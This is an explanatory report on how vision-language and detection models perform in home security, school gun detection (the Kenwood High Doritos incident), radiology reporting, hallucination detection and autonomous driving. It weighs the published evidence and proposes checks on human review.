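AT&T's home security service, Connected Life, combines Google's cameras with a hub and sensors from Abode, an alarm company. In November 2026, its customers began to get Google's descriptions, daily summary and video search. Chen (2026) reports in *Gemini for Home Joins AT&T Smart Security Platform* that the system has cellular and battery backup, and that customers can also pay for professional monitoring, in which staff respond when an alarm goes off. Before this rollout, Google customers who wanted both descriptions and monitoring had to combine them themselves.

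Chen doesn't say whether the monitoring staff see the descriptions or act on them. If they don't, the descriptions influence only the owner, and a door sensor can still bring help even if the model mistakes a burglar's crowbar for an umbrella.

If the monitoring staff do see the descriptions, they could use them to help decide whether an alarm is real. But if a faulty motion sensor goes off in an empty family room and the model describes a person there, the staff would seem to have two sources that agree, and might send the police. If the model describes a dog during a real break-in, they might dismiss the alarm. Showing them the clip along with the text would let them catch both mistakes, if they have time to watch it.

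## The school camera alert that took a snack bag for a gun

On the evening of October 20, 2025, police handcuffed and searched four teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, because software had flagged a bag of Doritos in one boy's hand as a gun. The software is Gun Detect, from the Virginia security company Omnilert. Omnilert (2026) describes its business as "AI-powered visual gun detection", and the school district describes a program that looks for objects with the characteristics of a firearm. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it is a VLM. An object detector usually outputs only a location in the image, a label and a score, unlike the home cameras that generate descriptions. The case matters here because a state watchdog, Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, investigated how the recognition error led to an armed response.

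The school board approved a $2.66 million contract with Omnilert in August 2023, according to Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023). By spring 2024 the software was running in all 165 district schools, on more than 7,000 cameras by the district's count and 9,500 by the inspector general's.

Two groups of people are supposed to check an alert before anyone calls the police. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's staff review any detection that scores above a threshold and forward the ones that look real. Safety staff in the district's central office then validate or cancel the alert, and contact the police only if they validate it. Principals and some other employees receive the same alerts, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

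### Nineteen minutes

The events marked "official" in the table come from that update, which the district and the police issued jointly. Those marked "alleged" come from the complaint the four students filed on November 17, 2026, as summarised in *Police drew guns on teens eating Doritos* (Winer, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

| Time (p.m.) | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 | The software flags the bag in 16-year-old Taki Allen's hand with 90% confidence, and Omnilert's reviewers confirm the threat | Alleged |
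| 7:04 | The alert goes out | Official |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it | Official |
| 7:05–7:06 | A second text tells every recipient about the cancellation | Alleged |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (the police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct | Official |
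| 7:17–7:19 | The principal opens the first text, enlarges the video and sends the officer a screenshot | Alleged |
| 7:19 | She texts two district officials that a student "looks like he's armed" | Alleged |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers to a "report of a suspicious person with a weapon" | Alleged |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | Official |

Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, gives the students' account of what happened next. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards the four boys. They ordered the boys to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapons. One officer then explained, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

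### Where the cancellation got lost

The first human check failed, if the complaint is right that Omnilert's reviewers confirmed the threat. The second caught the error within two minutes. The students allege that all fifteen people who had received the alert, five from the district and ten from the police department, also received the cancellation.

The cancellation was lost when the principal shared the picture outside the alert system. According to the complaint, the link in her text opened a page that showed the cancellation, but she enlarged the video instead and sent a screenshot to the resource officer's personal phone. The screenshot showed a boy holding something but not the alert's status. The officer forwarded it to the precinct, and the resulting dispatch was for a suspicious person with a weapon. A police employee who had seen the cancellation of an Omnilert alert had no obvious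 reason to connect it with that call.

The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to police who had already cleared the school grounds. Her account is compatible with the students'. According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general found that someone using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand could overlook the cancellation text. The principal may therefore have missed a cancellation that was on the page.

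The complaint also describes two later moments when someone might have stopped the response. The resource officer texted the principal that the object "looks like a blue gun", and she answered, "Right, but maybe not." The dispatch did not convey her doubt. The principal had texted the two district officials about two minutes before the dispatch, so a quick reply that the alert was no longer active could have prevented it.

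A small design change, printing "CANCELLED" across the video itself, might have helped more than either, because the screenshot would then have shown that the alert had been cancelled.

### Why 90% confidence is not a 90% chance of a gun

The software's score is almost certainly not a probability, though it is natural to read it as one. The students' lawyers do so in the press release *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), where they write that the system reported "a 90% probability of a gun being on campus".

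A detector computes its confidence score from the pixels. Developers can adjust the scores so that, in a test collection, nine out of ten detections with a score of 90% are guns. Without that adjustment, a higher score only means the software rates the image as more gun-like. Even an adjusted score is reliable only where guns are about as common as in the test collection, and they are far rarer in front of a school.

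Suppose a developer tests a detector on 9 pictures of guns and 1,000,000 pictures without guns. It flags all 9 guns and one harmless object, so 90% of its alerts are correct. The district then connects the same detector to 7,000 cameras, each of which produces 1,000 judgements a day. (All these figures are assumed, apart from the rough number of cameras.)

7,000 × 1,000 = 7,000,000 judgements a day

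7,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 7 false alerts a day, or 2,555 a year

If one real gun appears in a year and the detector catches it, 1 in 2,556 alerts is real, or about 0.04%. The detector is as accurate as it was in the test, where 90% of alerts were real. For even half of the alerts to be real, the detector could make only one false alert in about 2.6 billion judgements.

Human review removes most false alerts, but they still outnumber the real ones. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. In the example, that would leave about 102 false alerts a year alongside the one real gun, so about 1% of the alerts reaching the district would be real. Similarly, Matthews reports that fewer than 1% of the actual alerts forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required police notification.

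Seven false alerts a day is probably too low, so the match is partly luck. The Baltimore Banner reports that staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. If that means at least 2,000 over two years, and those were the 4% that passed the filter, the software flagged at least 50,000 objects, or about 68 a day.

The students instead describe the inspector general's figure as a false-positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews points out that some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert about a realistic toy gun may not require police, but it is not really a recognition error. So the share of alerts that were recognition errors is somewhat lower than 99%, but nobody has published it.

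Telling a principal who has just received an alert that "fewer than 1 in 100 of these need the police" would be much more useful than telling her "90%". The principal's text to the two officials began, "Omni alert is working", which suggests that she took the alert as a successful detection. Including the track record in the alert might have led her to wait for the reviewers, but it might also make someone hesitate when the gun is real.

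### "Functioned as intended"

Omnilert and the district both defended the system after the incident. Omnilert argued that the process "had functioned as intended" because the software detected a possible threat and passed it to people for review. Its spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, said the image "closely resembled a gun being held".

The inspector general's findings partly support this. The position and movement of Allen's hand contributed to the alert, along with the bag. He was holding something near his hip or pocket that extended slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle. Matthews adds that the object's reflective surface also contributed. Any detector sensitive enough to pick up a partly hidden handgun will sometimes flag similar images.

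Omnilert sold monitoring and notifications as well as the detector. The district set aside $560,000 a year for the monitoring service, and according to the complaint, the monitoring staff confirmed a threat that the district's reviewers dismissed almost at once. The layout of the notifications made the cancellation easy to miss. According to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), the complaint also quotes marketing in which Omnilert promised that the system could distinguish guns from "inert objects such as cell phones, hand tools, common office objects". Winer reports that after the students sued, Mitchell apologised for the fear that the boys and their relatives had felt and said that Omnilert was studying their claims.

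The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software doesn't consider race or gender and "focuses solely on the moving object". All four students are Black, and Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that bias played a part. The finding doesn't fully answer him, because a detector with no information about race can still make more mistakes about some people than others, for instance if it has more trouble separating a dark object from a dark hand. Testing for that would require comparing false-alert rates between groups. Davis also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police about white students, which examining the software couldn't settle.

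There is less public evidence about the system's benefits. Julian Jones, a county councilman who had asked for a review, said that the district and the police showed him cases where Omnilert "captured valuable information that helped prevent bad outcomes". They gave no number, and Jones didn't say whether the cases involved guns. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions an AI system that identified six real firearms, but in a different district.

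Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over the opposite error. In January 2025 a student shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. A student injured in the attack alleges that Omnilert's software was running but failed to identify the handgun before the first shot. Those claims are also unproven. If Omnilert raised the score needed for an alert, its software would raise fewer false alarms like the one at Kenwood but would probably miss more guns.

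### Who may call the police

The district told investigators that principals had received in-person training before the software went live. The inspector general's office couldn't verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. The office found that staff had held only a few meetings about the alert system and received no individual training. Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* reports that the principal had apparently never been trained on the tool and that the inspector general found a failure in how the district delegated authority. Investigators also found that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

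The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, hold biannual training with the police, and have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025.

The district had a protocol for handling alerts, and it worked for the first two minutes. The students therefore overstate the case when they accuse school officials in their complaint of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). The protocol failed when the principal, who had no authority to validate alerts, opened this one late and believed it. The rules required her to leave the decision to the central office even when she saw what looked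 like an armed student outside her school. She told investigators she had tried to contact safety staff, and a rule to call them first helps only if somebody answers. Removing principals from the list of people who receive alerts would prevent a repeat, but in a real attack the principal may be the person best placed to get students behind locked doors.

The students want compensatory and punitive damages. They also want a court order that stops the county and its schools from using Gun Detect, or any similar system, until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. According to the complaint, Gun Detect is still running at Kenwood.

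Their lawyers make more specific proposals on *Omnilert*, a case page from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. They recommend that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone and tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. They also recommend that nobody override a cancellation without the designated reviewers' agreement, and that an alert alone not justify a stop or a search.

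Putting cancellations into the dispatch system comes closest to fixing what went wrong at Kenwood, because dispatchers would see the correction. But it would fail if the dispatcher didn't know that the report had started with a camera, and the 7:21 dispatch described only a suspicious person with a weapon. The system would have to match reports by place and time, so that any report of a gun at Kenwood that evening brought up the alert cancelled at 7:06. Even then, the dispatcher couldn't safely ignore the call, since someone could bring a real gun fifteen minutes after a false alarm, but could tell the officers about the cancelled alert before they arrived.

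## Draft reports and answers from medical images

The principal at Kenwood judged a picture by zooming in on her phone, but a radiologist who checks a model's draft report has the full-size image, years of training and the authority to change every word. If people can reliably catch a wrong description before anyone acts on it, they should be able to do so in a hospital.

### Drafts in daily use at Northwestern

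Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago, has used a VLM to draft reports on X-rays of every part of the body. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied its use between November 2023 and April 2024. The model is small, with 86 million parameters in the image encoder and 125 million in the language model. It receives the new X-ray, an earlier one for comparison, and a short text giving the type of examination, the reason for it and the radiologist's name. It typically produces a draft within three seconds. The radiologist opens the draft in the usual reporting software, edits it and signs it, and other doctors base their decisions on the signed report.

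The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists read with a draft to 11,980 that the same radiologists had read before they started using the model. The average time per report fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The margin of error on that 29.4-second drop is wide (±21.5 seconds), but radiologists who didn't use the model showed no change over the same period. The drafts weren't randomly assigned, so radiologists could have chosen them for the X-rays where they expected a draft to help.

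They edited the model's drafts before signing them. In a typical chest report, the number of words they added, removed or replaced was 31% of the draft's length, and in reports on other parts of the body it was 63%. Some of those edits were probably stylistic.

Other radiologists then rated 800 reports without knowing which half had been written with drafts. They found no significant difference in accuracy, wording or number of omissions. The raters all gave the same accuracy score to only 61.4% of the reports, so a small difference would have been hard to detect. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of those written without, but a mistake is corrected only if someone notices it. The reports written with drafts seem to have been about as good as those written without, but the study doesn't show how many false statements the drafts contained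 or how many of them the radiologists removed.

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* reports a more direct comparison. Two junior radiologists read each patient's images separately, one starting from a model's draft and the other without one, and a senior radiologist revised and finalised the reports. Reports that started from the model's draft had a higher average quality score, 4.36 against 4.12. The senior radiologist's review gave these reports a second human check. Readers in the Northwestern study worked without trainees and had no such check.

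Unedited AI drafts can be nearly as good as radiologists' reports, though raters often find fault with both. A systematic review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, describes a chest X-ray study with 8,580 ratings for each kind of report. Raters accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports. They found that 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports had missed something.

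### Urgent findings

Northwestern also tested whether the drafts could be used to move urgent cases to the front of the queue. Software searched each draft for an unexpected pneumothorax serious enough to need attention. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and it can kill. The test covered 97,651 X-rays, and no doctor saw the alerts.

The software flagged 78 X-rays, and the radiologists' final reports confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of them. It caught 24 of the 33 cases that met the study's definition of urgent and unexpected, or 72.7%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 56% and 85%. Huang and colleagues also report a specificity of 99.9%, but nearly all the X-rays were free of the condition, and software that never flagged anything would have scored 100%.

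A flag was typically ready 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists typically alerted the clinical team after 24.5 minutes. The time saved could matter a great deal in a few cases. A preliminary reading missed one patient's large pneumothorax, so the patient went home from the emergency department, and the hospital called them back six hours later.

In eight of the nine cases the software missed, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain. The drafts said there was no significant pneumothorax. A radiologist who started from one of those drafts would have had to notice a faint sign on the image and then overrule the draft.

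Huang and colleagues wrote that further evaluation might lay the groundwork for regulatory approval of the flagging system. Eight of the 14 researchers reported patents at some stage of the application process.

### When the AI is known to be wrong

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether doctors catch errors by planting some in draft reports. The pilot study used 20 chest CT scans and three readers, two of them still in training. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original reports and put one to three errors into half of them, including invented and missing findings. The readers started from a draft for some scans and from a standard template for the rest.

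Drafts cut the median time from 573 to 435 seconds. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors in reports that began as drafts (8 errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 in the others (11 in 29). The difference is not statistically significant. If about half of the 30 drafts had at least one planted error, the readers started with 15 or more and probably removed many of them. But the researchers don't report how many planted errors survived, and the final count excludes errors that the independent radiologist considered minor. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which one of them co-founded.

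The software in this pilot highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was true. The highlighting shows the reader what to check on the scan, which helps with invented findings. It can't help with omissions, because a missing finding leaves nothing to highlight.

Other experiments directly measured how often a wrong suggestion changed the reader's answer, but the suggestions were ratings or marks on the image, not drafts. In a study that RSNA (2023), the Radiological Society of North America, publicised, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that was presented as an AI's but simulated by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives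 the results by the radiologists' level of experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on scans where the AI sometimes marked a harmless feature.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion → wrong suggestion | Harmless brain scans rated clear: no AI → false AI finding |
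|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% → 19.8% | 19 of 30 → 7 of 30 |
| Moderate | 81.3% → 24.8% | 18 of 30 → 14 of 30 |
| A great deal | 82.3% → 45.5% | 19 of 30 → 19 of 30 |

The mammogram column somewhat overstates the harm because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones, which presumably helped. Even so, very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The most experienced readers of the brain scans ignored all the false findings, although each group had only a few readers.

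Experience seems to protect readers less when the AI misses something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment from July 2026 in which ten breast-screening readers judged 60 cases, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious areas. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same experiment.

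When the AI marked harmless areas, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases, compared with 21% without the AI. In one example, six of the ten readers had wanted to recall a healthy woman, but only two did after seeing the AI's three marks. The marks had suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, which may have reassured the readers.

Readers may have become less inclined to recall anyone by the second round, which could also explain why they missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. Because every reader worked without AI first, the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the AI. Eye-tracking provides some support for the AI explanation. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often (0.44 times a second, down from 0.47) and for slightly less time. These differences are small next to a 32-point drop in sensitivity, so many of the extra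 misses may have been cancers that the readers looked at and dismissed.

A draft that leaves out a tumour might do more harm than a missing mark on the image, because the draft also fluently describes the organ as healthy. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes people more likely to defer to AI, but found no study that had tested this directly. As a precaution, radiologists could note their own findings before they open the draft, though this would use up some of the 29 seconds saved.

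### Diagnoses without a scan

A radiologist can at least compare the draft with the image, but the draft may depend little on what the image shows. The Northwestern model receives the reason for the examination along with the X-ray, and "knee pain after joint replacement" is enough to suggest a plausible report even without the image.

In the no-image test described earlier, Asadi and colleagues found that medical benchmarks were among the easiest for leading models of late 2025 to answer without the pictures. The table shows results for two, MedXpertQA-MM (clinical cases) and MicroVQA (microscope images). Random guessing among five options would score 20%.

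| Model | MedXpertQA-MM: no images | With images | MicroVQA: no images | With images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 43.8% | 61.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 44.9% | 63.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 32.1% | 68.8% |

By these figures, Gemini-3-Pro is an exception to the researchers' claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. It gained 39.9 points from the images on MedXpertQA-MM and 36.7 on MicroVQA. It was the newer of the two Gemini models and used the images more than the older one did.

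Some benchmarks barely test vision. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters was trained on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from the ReXVQA benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading VLM in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have learned patterns in how the questions and options were written. A hospital that chose a VLM by its score on that benchmark could end up with one that reads X-rays badly.

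Asadi and colleagues also told Gemini-3-Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked it for a diagnosis. They did this 200 times each for a skin mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. Most answers named a disease, and the rest were "normal" or gave no diagnosis. Common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours.

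Models can also invent normal findings. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray that didn't exist, GPT-5 wrote a report in the standard format and concluded "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality detected". A false report of a heart attack would probably prompt someone to look at the ECG trace, but few people would question a normal report on a patient who seems well.

Chat apps described missing images less often than the same companies' models did through an API, the interface that other software, such as a hospital's, would normally use. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" made the apps fail about as often as the API models, and a program might well add such a line automatically, even after a failed upload. Telling models to base their statements on the visual evidence also made them fail more often, and most then described nonexistent images 90% to 100% of the time.

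### Asking ten times

A hospital needs some warning of which answers to doubt. One method is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether it agrees with itself. The software groups the answers by meaning, so that "no pneumothorax" and "no air around the lung" count as the same answer, and then computes the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of answers in each group, and Σ is the sum over the groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The result is called semantic entropy because it measures disagreement in meaning rather than wording.

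Suppose a model answers a question about a chest X-ray ten times. Seven answers mean pneumonia, two mean fluid around the lung and one means a normal lung:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80 nats

If all ten answers mean pneumonia, H = −(1 × ln 1) = 0. If all ten differ in meaning, H = ln 10 ≈ 2.30. A hospital could send every answer whose H is above some threshold to a doctor.

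Semantic entropy on its own doesn't show whether the answers depend on the image. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to add this in *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering*, a paper at MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing. Their method, VASE, also puts the question to the model with a distorted copy of the image. It then exaggerates the difference between the two sets of answers before computing the entropy:

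VASE = H(softmax(s + α(s − s′)))

The groups' shares are s for the original image and s′ for the distorted one, α sets the strength of the exaggeration, and softmax turns the results back into positive shares that add up to one.

Suppose a model answers two questions about an image ten times each and never varies its answer to either, so plain entropy is 0 for both. When the image is distorted, the answers to the first question split five to five, while nine of the ten answers to the second stay the same. With α = 1 and each answer's probability taken as its share of the ten, VASE is 0.37 for the first question and 0.54 for the second. The second answer scores worse because it hardly changed when the image did, which suggests that it came from the language prior.

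In *HEDGE*, Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025) tested both scores and a simpler one, RadFlag. RadFlag is the share of answers that disagree with a baseline answer, which the model gives with its randomness set very low. In the pneumonia example, RadFlag would be 0.3 if the baseline answer was pneumonia. For each question, they collected the baseline answer, ten answers about the original image and ten about copies they had slightly rotated, shifted, recoloured or made noisy. They used 451 radiology questions and 500 questions about images from inside the digestive tract.

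The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect detection. The figures are for the researchers' default prompt, with a language model deciding which answers mean the same thing.

| Questions | Model | Semantic entropy | RadFlag | VASE |
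|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology (VQA-RAD) | LLaVA-Med | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.732 |
| | MedGemma | 0.689 | 0.667 | 0.712 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.733 |
| Digestive tract (KvasirVQA-x1) | LLaVA-Med | 0.786 | 0.782 | 0.782 |
| | MedGemma | 0.629 | 0.625 | 0.638 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.866 | 0.839 | 0.877 |

An AUC of 0.71 means that in 29% of such pairs the correct answer looks at least as doubtful as the false one. This would be useful for deciding which answers a doctor should check first, but it isn't good enough for releasing the rest unchecked. Across all prompts and ways of grouping, the AUC ranged from 0.522, close to chance, to 0.891. The researchers used another language model to compare the answers with reference answers and decide which were false, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

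The evidence that VASE improves on plain entropy is mixed. One of the MICCAI reviewers put its largest gain in AUC at 1.3%. Liao and colleagues replied that it also beat a rival method, VL-Uncertainty, by 2.09%. Two of the three reviewers still recommended rejection, one partly because no clinicians had tested the method, but the conference accepted the paper. The HEDGE tests also included LLaVA-Med and VQA-RAD, which Liao and colleagues had used. When a language model did the grouping, plain entropy did slightly better than VASE for LLaVA-Med under all four prompts, but VASE did better every time for MedGemma on the same questions.

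Accuracy also depends on how many times the software asks the model the same question. Semantic entropy was no better than chance with a single answer, because there is no disagreement to measure. VASE reached 0.59 to 0.75 with just one original and one distorted image. Gautam and colleagues found little improvement beyond 10 to 15 answers for each kind of image. Even with ten of each, the model has to answer every question 21 times.

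### One wrong answer every time

Disagreement can reveal an error only if the model sometimes answers differently. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) gives an example where the answer stayed the same. Researchers asked InternVL3-38B which structure a large dark mass on a scan was growing from, and it named the pituitary gland, at the base of the brain. It gave the same answer when they replaced the scan with an unrelated image or a blank one.

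If a model repeats a false answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it had repeated a correct one. VASE also fails if the model gives that false answer for the distorted copies of the image. All the answers then form one group with a share of 1, so the score is 0. The wording of the question can cause this because it stays the same every time. For example, a question that mentions a "large mass" implies that there is one.

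Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, looked for the point at which a model should stop answering. They added noise or blur to medical images in steps until the last image was entirely black, and gave the model the option to decline at every step. Before damaging an image, they checked that the model answered correctly and confidently, with an entropy below 0.30 nats. (They computed it from the probabilities of the answer options in one pass. With two options, 0.30 nats is roughly a 91% to 9% split.)

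Of the three models tested, only MedGemma gave enough confident, correct answers to study. LLaVA-Med was almost never confident. Ovis declined nearly all the questions about X-rays and photographs of the retina, even with clean images.

The researchers then found the level of damage at which MedGemma's share of confident, correct answers had dropped to what it would get by always giving the most common answer. At that level it still answered between 16% and 100% of the questions, depending on the type of image and damage, and a system that relied on it to decline would have let those answers through. Low entropy did not consistently indicate that the evidence was still sufficient. These percentages are not error rates, because some of the answers were correct and a few of the images may still have shown enough.

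A simple classifier using MedGemma's internal activity predicted whether the model would answer or decline with an AUC of 0.895 to 0.994, but this doesn't measure whether the model's decision was right.

### Training a model to notice the wrong scan

Detecting some of these failures doesn't require a VLM. For example, every pixel in a blank image has the same value, so a few lines of code can catch it. A real scan of the right kind from the wrong patient is harder to detect.

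Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that ordinary training gives a model little reason to care. The penalty for ignoring the image is the amount of information the image adds once the question is known:

extra training loss = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

If the image always shows the answer to a yes/no question, but the answer is yes 90% of the time, a model that ignores the image can still get its average loss down to 0.33 nats, compared with 0.69 if yes and no are equally common. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model isn't taught how to handle them.

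The researchers paired each of 3,000 training questions with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind, and trained the model to decline to answer in the last three cases. In an earlier stage, they trained the projector to match questions with the right images. They trained ten models this way, some more than once, on material ranging from chest X-rays and pathology slides to documents and video.

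Before training, the models answered 45% to 88% of the questions with invalid images as if nothing were wrong, compared with 3% to 18% afterwards. The trained models never did this with blank images, and most of their remaining failures involved a wrong image of the same kind as the right one. In a hospital, such an image could be another patient's chest X-ray. Comparing the patient number stored with the image against the one on the request is a more reliable safeguard than asking the model.

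The trained models also declined to answer some questions even when given the right image. Across four training runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point, the refusal rate ranged from 3.5% to 25%. A blind person trying to read a medicine bottle alone would find a 25% refusal rate hard to accept, but a radiologist who gets no draft can dictate the report as before and, going by Northwestern's figures, lose about half a minute.

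## Driving models' descriptions of the road and their actions

A radiologist can spend minutes comparing a draft report with the image. A car at 40 km/h covers 11 metres every second, so nobody has time to read a model's description of the road and correct it before the car acts. The only checks fast enough are other software and a driver watching the road.

### Adviser or driver

Traditional self-driving software has separate modules that detect objects, predict where they will go, plan a path and turn the path into steering and braking. A VLM can be added to advise the planner. It might write "Pedestrian about to step off the kerb, slow down", which the planner then takes into account. The planner still has its own detections, so it can override bad advice.

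A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs the path itself. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides a VLA into a visual encoder, a language backbone and an action decoder. The first two make up a VLM. The decoder turns the backbone's vectors into movements, which for a car usually means a series of positions over the next few seconds. AutoVLA adds 2,048 "action tokens" to the language model's vocabulary and writes a path as ten of them, much as it would write a sentence. Other decoders start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a path.

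Some VLMs are used to develop driving systems but do not run in the car. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists annotation and teaching among the roles of language in these systems, along with giving instructions and generating actions. A VLM that only labels training data can still pass its errors on to the model trained on those labels.

### On public roads in 2026

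The Chinese carmaker XPENG has put a VLA in its customers' cars. The full rollout of the second generation began on September 22, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). XPENG describes the system as supervised, so the driver has to keep watching. Volkswagen will be the first outside customer, according to Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng Announces* (2026).

XPENG's second-generation vision-language-action (VLA) model doesn't use a language model to translate between what it sees and how it drives, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March*. There may therefore be no written description of the road for anyone to check, even afterwards.

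XPENG's robotaxi uses the same VLA. In August it qualified for tests on certain roads in Guangzhou with no safety operator in the driver's seat, according to a Chinese report from 凤凰网科技, *小鹏汽车宣布进入主驾无人关键道路验证阶段，第二代VLA实现L2至L4能力贯通* (2026). The company was aiming for pilot operations in 2026 and fully autonomous service by 2027, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Xpeng unveils mass-produced Level 4 robo-taxi built on GX platform in Guangzhou*.

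NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write out their reasoning. The company opened Alpamayo 2 Super to commercial use on August 4 (钛媒体, *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*). Mercedes-Benz plans to use Alpamayo in future cars, together with a safety system called Halos (Zurvas, *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*, 2026). Neither announcement shows that Alpamayo already drives anyone's car. A reasoning model also has to run within a car's limits on computing power and delay (NVIDIA, *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits*, 2026), so the version in a car may be smaller than the one researchers test.

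All the experiments described below took place in laboratories. None of them tested XPENG's system, and the studies of VLMs as advisers don't show that any carmaker uses one that way on public roads.

### Adding a pedestrian to a real scene

Most driving benchmarks consist of ordinary traffic, where a model can score well by continuing as before. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether driving models react to something directly in their path. It used 3,228 real scenes from NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark, and 1,045 from a collection published by NVIDIA, all with the car moving at 5 to 40 km/h.

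The researchers added three hazards to each scene, one at a time: a pedestrian crossing the road, a pedestrian standing still and a stationary car. The recordings showed where the real car had gone next, so they could put each hazard exactly where the real car's front bumper would be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later. That gave 12 edited versions of every scene, or 51,276 in total. They drew the object into the camera views and the preceding frames, and changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow.

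Each model planned one path for the original scene and one for the edited scene, starting from the same random seed. Any difference between the paths must therefore come from the added object. The score P is the share of plans that cause no collision and, for the NAVSIM scenes, also stay on the drivable surface. The researchers scored both plans in the edited scene:

ΔP = P(plan made with the hazard in view) − P(plan made without it)

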